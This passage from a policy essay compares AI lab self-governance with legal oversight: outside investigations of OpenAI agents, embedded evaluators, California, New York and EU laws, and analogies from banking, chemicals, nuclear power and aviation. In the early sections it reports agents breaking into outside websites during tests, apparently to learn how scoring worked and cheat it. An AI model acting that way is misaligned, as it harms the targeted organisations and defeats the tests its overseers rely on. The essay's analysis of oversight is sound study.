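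The filing is better evidence that incidents happened than that Anthropic handled them promptly. It shows that the public could learn of each incident it describes by the filing date at the latest. But securities law focuses on what matters to investors, and does not generally require a filing to state when an engineer first noticed a problem or when the company warned the owner of a website. Nobody can compare Anthropic's delays with OpenAI's until Anthropic supplies those dates for each incident.

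Some incidents involve several labs. Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber capabilities, found that an OpenAI model had got into an outside website during one of Irregular's tests. According to OpenAI, Irregular paused the tests and reported related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment. If one lab publishes a notice about an incident at a shared contractor, outsiders have good reason to ask the contractor's other lab clients for their notices.

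### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine its agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, but invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about its data and pointed out that the data were incomplete.

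METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. OpenAI gave the three researchers more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because there was so much material. METR took no fee, as is its policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

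OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers therefore could not examine what happened to the warning in late May or why the alert on 27 June had so little effect. The public has only OpenAI's answers to these questions, which are the most important ones for governance.

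OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private report contained more than 100. METR could say at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it wrote that OpenAI had not, except where noted. Any lab could easily allow this safeguard, because such a statement can alert readers to a serious omission without revealing the secret.

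The inquiry was still useful because it let outsiders test OpenAI's first explanation against the evidence and correct it. In July, OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents' main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it. OpenAI's own staff might have reached the same conclusion without outside help.

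METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with labs and had worried that a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators. It says these concerns influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, but not its main conclusions. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

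### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since agreed to longer arrangements. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four embedded evaluators: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and Goodfire (a start-up that studies how models work internally).

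| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, October | Four evaluators at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What it may see | Data that OpenAI supplied about an agreed period | Much of what an employee can see | Whatever the agreed scope covers |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
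| Who pays | No fee; about $400,000 of free model use | Presumably no fee, given METR's policy | Presumably no fee for METR; unclear for the others |
| Can it stop a release | No | Apparently not | Apparently not |

Anthropic's arrangement is the strongest of these on paper. Three people working for six days at OpenAI could put in 18 working days, while six people at Anthropic could put in about 120 in just one month. The people at Anthropic can also pursue a problem that neither side anticipated when signing the agreement. An evaluator with a fixed scope may see an alarming message about another project and have no right to ask about it.

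The right to publish is at least as important as access, because an evaluator that cannot stop a release can influence it only by persuading people. Anthropic has no veto, so METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion, provided the company redacts as narrowly as it promises. OpenAI could treat a lot of material as "confidential", and even a polite request for delay could push a report past a launch. Evaluators could reduce both problems by publishing the date of each request and saying whether a redaction affected their conclusions.

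Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so a statement that outsiders have examined a model means little unless readers know which evaluator examined it and under what terms. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but wants the whole industry to adopt the rest of its proposals for slowing down. Unlike its former promise to pause, the commitment to accept embedded evaluators puts Anthropic at little disadvantage if competitors do not follow.

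OpenAI's choice of Transluce is encouraging, because Transluce had publicly reported misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents two months earlier. But Transluce found that misbehaviour in data on the open web and didn't need OpenAI's permission to publish. An evaluator that signs an agreement with a lab gets far better evidence but gives up some of its freedom to publish. The public will learn most if some investigators work inside the labs and others stay outside.

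Evaluators inside a lab also depend on employees to answer their questions. OpenAI's dismissal of METR's technical contact, whatever the full reasons for it, may make other staff more careful about what they say.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners whom American regulators place in large banks. The comparison is reasonable because people who spend months inside an institution can learn how decisions are actually made and check what managers say against the records, so they are much harder to mislead than someone who visits for two days.

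Resident examiners, however, get their powers from law. A bank cannot choose a friendlier examiner or end an examination that is going badly. Examiners can inspect its books and question its officers under oath, and corruptly obstructing them is a federal crime. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop and can remove the managers responsible. Unlike METR, which says it needs the goodwill of labs, examiners can keep working without a bank's goodwill because national banks must pay fees to the regulator.

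Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, METR can publish its findings. This partly makes up for its lack of legal power, but only if directors, customers or governments act on what they read. A regulator can compel a bank to correct a dangerous practice even if the public doesn't know about it, whereas Anthropic could publish METR's objections in full and still release the model.

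Examiners who have legal powers may also fail to use them. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded meetings that she said showed her colleagues deferring to the bank. The New York Fed rejected her account. The danger she described could be greater at an AI lab, where evaluators may share friends, professional interests and future job prospects with the people they assess. METR could reduce this danger by rotating its staff between labs and barring them from joining a lab they have recently examined.

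## Comparing self-governance with legal oversight

An outside evaluator such as METR can work inside a lab only while the lab allows it. A law can add four things that a voluntary commitment lacks: a duty to inform someone outside the company, a penalty, an independent investigator, and a power to stop a release. The laws that now apply to AI labs provide only some of these.

### California, New York and the European Union

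California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to the Californian law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules for them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

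A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way for developers to meet the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the act, but it has to show its compliance another way.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
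| Duty to inform | Public safety framework, and a public report with each new model | Same | Safety documents go mainly to the regulator |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
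| Investigator | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | The Commission's AI Office, which can examine the model |
| Power to stop a release | None | None on safety grounds | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

### What a lab has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish summaries of its tests for catastrophic risks by the time it releases the model. A developer that publishes them late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI did with Grok 4, could now be fined. The law exempts releases made primarily to develop or evaluate the model, but a lab would struggle to claim this exemption for an "experimental" model open to the public.

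SB 53 also covers models that the public never uses. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law therefore applies in part to Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

The rules on reporting incidents set short deadlines but cover a narrow range of incidents. A lab must report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It must also report any harm from a catastrophic risk. The only other reportable incident is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause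 actual harm.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare site, but no one has shown that either break-in injured anyone. SB 53 therefore did not require OpenAI to report them unless the deception category applied. The 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act would not have helped, because the act defines reportable incidents in the same way. Neither law requires a lab to warn an organisation that the lab's model has attacked it. The reports go to a state office and are exempt from public records laws. Each state will produce only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

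New York improves on California in setting when the reporting period begins. California counts 15 days from the discovery of an incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* counts either from discovery or from when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A lab whose staff saw the evidence in June but misunderstood it until July would find it harder to claim that it knew nothing in June.

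The EU's code comes closest to covering a break-in that harms nobody. Signatories have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

### Fines large enough to matter

Suppose a lab can earn an extra 50 million (treating dollars and euros as equal) by skipping a test it promised and releasing a model a month early. California can fine it at most 1 million for the violation, so the lab profits even if the attorney general is certain to find out. New York's fine of 3 million for a repeat offence makes little difference. If the lab has a worldwide turnover of 20 billion, the EU can fine it up to 600 million. The expected fine then exceeds the gain if the chance of a full fine is above 50/600, or about 8%.

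Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real chance would have to be higher. But a small fine can cost a company more than its face value, because the case creates a public finding that customers and investors can read. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed fines of up to $10 million, which would still have been too low in this example.

### Who can investigate, and who can stop a model

The European Commission can request information, ask for access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and request that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can be fined just for refusing to hand over information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. This gives the AI Office a power that METR lacked at OpenAI, where the company decided which dates the inquiry could cover.

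The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that these may intensify. Private talks suit a new regulator that still has much to learn from the companies, but outsiders cannot see what the office objected to and what it allowed.

The EU does not license AI models, so a lab can release one first and the AI Office can act afterwards. This works reasonably well for a model that runs on the company's own servers, since the company can switch it off, but a recall is nearly useless once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights.

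California's SB 53 gives nobody the power to delay a launch. New York forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not the model's safety. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's new office can write rules to carry out the law, and the labs will pay its running costs. This gives it an important advantage over its Californian counterpart.

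### When a lab writes its own rules

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both allow fines for a large developer that violates its own safety framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, which is probably the most valuable thing in either law. But neither law specifies how safe a model has to be. They mostly require a lab to write, publish and follow its own rules.

Holding labs to their own frameworks can reward vagueness. If one lab promises to test every model against ten named threats, another promises "appropriate testing", and each tests for only nine of the threats, only the first has broken the law. The first lab's lawyer would suggest rewriting the framework, which the lab may do at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's law requires a framework that describes the lab's methods "in detail", and the state's office could use its rule-making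 power to specify how much detail is enough.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and finds that the law agrees with them only partially or vaguely. It calls the law foundational but limited, which seems fair.

The EU's act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have promised to. Under the code, developers still write their own frameworks and propose what level of risk is acceptable, but they must cover four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The AI Office can also require changes.

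SB 53 does not require anyone outside a lab to check that the lab is complying. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law only requires a lab to describe how it uses third parties. Illinois's law is the only one of the three state laws to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that Illinois has enacted it.

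### Attempts to override the states

Technology companies and the Trump administration have pressed for one national rule in place of the state laws, but in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). That December, Trump signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct it. Because an order cannot repeal a state law by itself, Congress or a court would have to act. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding the states will require a bipartisan compromise.

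Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have drafted federal AI legislation. Their June 2026 draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), independent organisations would verify labs' compliance, violations would carry fines of up to $1 million each per day, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's activities in an emergency.

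On paper, this is stronger than SB 53 on penalties, investigation and the power to stop a release, but it would override state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considered the July bill an improvement but objected that it still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

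The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Fifty conflicting laws would be a burden, but New York has currently copied most of California's definitions, and a lab can meet both states' incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Both laws also allow state officials to accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

SB 53 states that it does not apply if federal law overrides it. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differences between states to persist after Democrats take control of both chambers in January, although a federal standard is possible.

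### Early access and a forced withdrawal

The federal government has already stopped a release without a new law. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October 2026, treats the resulting system as licensing in practice.

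These 19 days show that the state can act faster than its critics assume, but they also show the danger of acting under undisclosed rules. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. A lab cannot prepare for a test it has not seen, and voters cannot tell whether officials acted on evidence, commercial lobbying or a grudge. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", so people would have suspected a political motive even if the decision was sound.

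This objection to discretionary oversight is serious, and it resembles the objection to founder control. An official who can withdraw a model without giving reasons is as hard to correct as a chief executive who can release one without listening to anybody. Officials have some grounds for secrecy, since a full account of what a model can break into might help attackers. They could still publish an order's legal basis, the standard they applied and the expiry date, and show the technical evidence to a judge in private. Bullock similarly argues for federal oversight that is transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate. A statutory emergency power would be a better starting point than export controls, because Congress could write those limits into it.

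### Two investigations and a lawsuit

Nolan reports that around the beginning of October 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

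An attorney general can subpoena evidence that OpenAI kept outside METR's inquiry, such as the records of the internal warning in late May. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. An attorney general can ask for the warning messages and find out who read them.

The FTC's authority rests on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and deception is easiest to prove against a company that made a specific promise. Like SB 53, this authority may therefore place the greatest burden on the labs that have published the most.

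Private groups have also gone to court. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders. They had to use a general law because only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53.

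A court has advantages over the Commerce Department because it hears both sides, gives reasons and allows appeals. But private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. A judge may also hesitate to halt an entire industry when legislators have just chosen to regulate it by requiring disclosure. The case could still force the companies to reconcile what they tell the public about the danger with what they tell a court.

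### Chemicals: a code without sanctions

Other dangerous industries have tried to govern themselves, and some of the results are measurable. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. America's chemical trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. In the early years, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

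In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other American chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions that factories must report to the government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same business. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found some evidence that they improved more slowly. The most likely explanation is that a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner plants.

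Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) also found that Responsible Care did not reduce members' pollution, but in a companion study they found that members had far fewer accidents than comparable companies. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, self-governance at an AI lab should work best for dangers that threaten the lab itself, such as the theft of its model weights, and worst for harm to outsiders.

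The comparison with AI is close on incentives, since the labs' early safety frameworks were also industry-written codes without sanctions. It is weaker on visibility. Responsible Care had well over 100 members, many of them unknown to the public, whereas there are only a handful of AI labs, and constant attention from journalists and their own staff makes misconduct harder to conceal. However, King and Lenox could expose the programme's failure only because a law had made every large factory report its emissions in the same units, and no such register exists for AI.

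### Nuclear power: peer inspection beside a regulator

The most successful example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are not public, but chief executives learn how their peers have done, and the industry's insurer considers the results. Safety records improved greatly over the following decades, but the government also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is impossible to say how much the institute contributed.

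The companies cooperated because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the country against all of them, which is why Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute is titled *Hostages of Each Other*. Yet the institute needed the government's help with stubborn members. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

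AI labs could copy the inspections, and a disaster at one lab might well bring harsh rules for all of them. But electricity companies at the time mostly had local monopolies, so an inspector from another utility was not a rival. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars. Independent evaluators avoid this problem. The nuclear case supports peer pressure mainly when it is backed by a regulator that can close a plant.

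### Boeing: a regulator that relied on the company

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of the opposite arrangement, in which a regulator has ample legal power but leaves much of the checking to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to certify parts of an aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing fitted the MAX with software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not understand the change. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

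In 2020, a House of Representatives committee investigating the crashes found that some Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA had known of problems and not reported them to the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

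This comparison applies best when a lab's own staff certify its compliance, or when an auditor depends on the lab for work. It does not prove that delegation always fails, since the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. The FAA also had the power to ground the MAX, which it did for 20 months. AI regulators would start in a weaker position, because frontier models have no agreed equivalent of aviation's detailed certification standards.

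### The case for leaving safety to the labs

Supporters of self-governance argue first that the people who trained a model know its weaknesses better than any official does, and that a regulator who misunderstands the technology may demand useless tests that take staff away from useful ones. Boeing's engineers did know more than the FAA, but some of them kept quiet, so expertise alone is not enough. It is a good reason to let labs design tests, but not to let them be the only people who see the results.

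Speed is a better argument for self-governance. A company can change a safeguard in an afternoon. New York first passed its law in 2025, but the law will not take effect until 2027, after the labs have released several more generations of models. However, a legislature does not need to keep up with every model if it sets lasting duties, such as telling the truth about test results, and leaves the details to an agency. Companies also do not always act quickly, as OpenAI's late warning to the Australian government showed.

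Flexibility matters because nobody yet knows which tests will predict danger. If Congress had written the best practices of 2023 into law, labs might still be running quick biology quizzes that their models now pass easily. But a lab can use the same freedom to loosen a rule that becomes expensive, as the pressure on Anthropic's promise to pause suggests. A law can allow changes and still require a lab to give notice, explain its reasons and get an outside opinion before weakening a safeguard.

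Weak state capacity is perhaps the most uncomfortable point for supporters of regulation. The Australian agency was itself slow to act on that warning, and Britain's AI Security Institute ran out of time when it examined GPT-6 Astra. A regulator with legal duties and too few engineers may give the public false confidence. However, governments can buy capacity more easily than companies can remove their own conflicts of interest. New York, for example, decided to fund its office by charging the labs, and a regulator can also hire evaluators who already have the necessary skills.

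The last argument against legal oversight is that if American law slows American labs, developers in China, who are not bound by it, may catch up. This is a serious objection to a long halt of the kind the non-profits want from the court in San Francisco. It is a weak objection to a duty to publish a safety report or disclose a break-in, which costs almost nothing compared with training a model. Among companies that sell in the same market, law can reduce competitive pressure, because each lab knows that its rivals face the same rule. The EU's act, for instance, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

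All five arguments assume that a lab wants to use its advantages for the public's benefit. The employees who wrote the "Right to Warn" letter doubted this. They wrote that companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and said they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were sufficient to change this. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted this passage when considering an earlier AI bill.

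### Law that enforces and audits company-written rules

Enforced self-regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), is a middle position between leaving labs alone and having officials write every test. A company writes rules suited to its own work, a regulator approves them or sends them back, the company monitors itself, and violations are punishable by law. The labs contribute their expertise and can propose changes quickly, but the regulator decides whether their rules are good enough.

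SB 53 includes the punishment but not the approval. Illinois has added an auditor. The EU's version is closer to the full model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a lab facing questions about a serious risk can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding. The FRONTIER Act would combine outside verification with daily fines. In the earlier example, the lab could be fined up to $50 million for a 50-day violation, enough to cancel what it gained by skipping the test.

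Any such system is weakest at the auditor, and under the White House accord of September 2026, labs appear free to choose their own. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much that matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again. Auditors in this group reported much more honestly, and the factories then cut their pollution.

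An AI audit involves more judgement than measuring smoke, and few firms can do one, so random assignment would be harder. But a regulator could still choose the auditor from an approved list, pay it from a levy on the labs and repeat a sample of its tests. The regulator would also need to set a minimum standard for the labs' frameworks, so that a lab could not pass its audit by writing weak rules.
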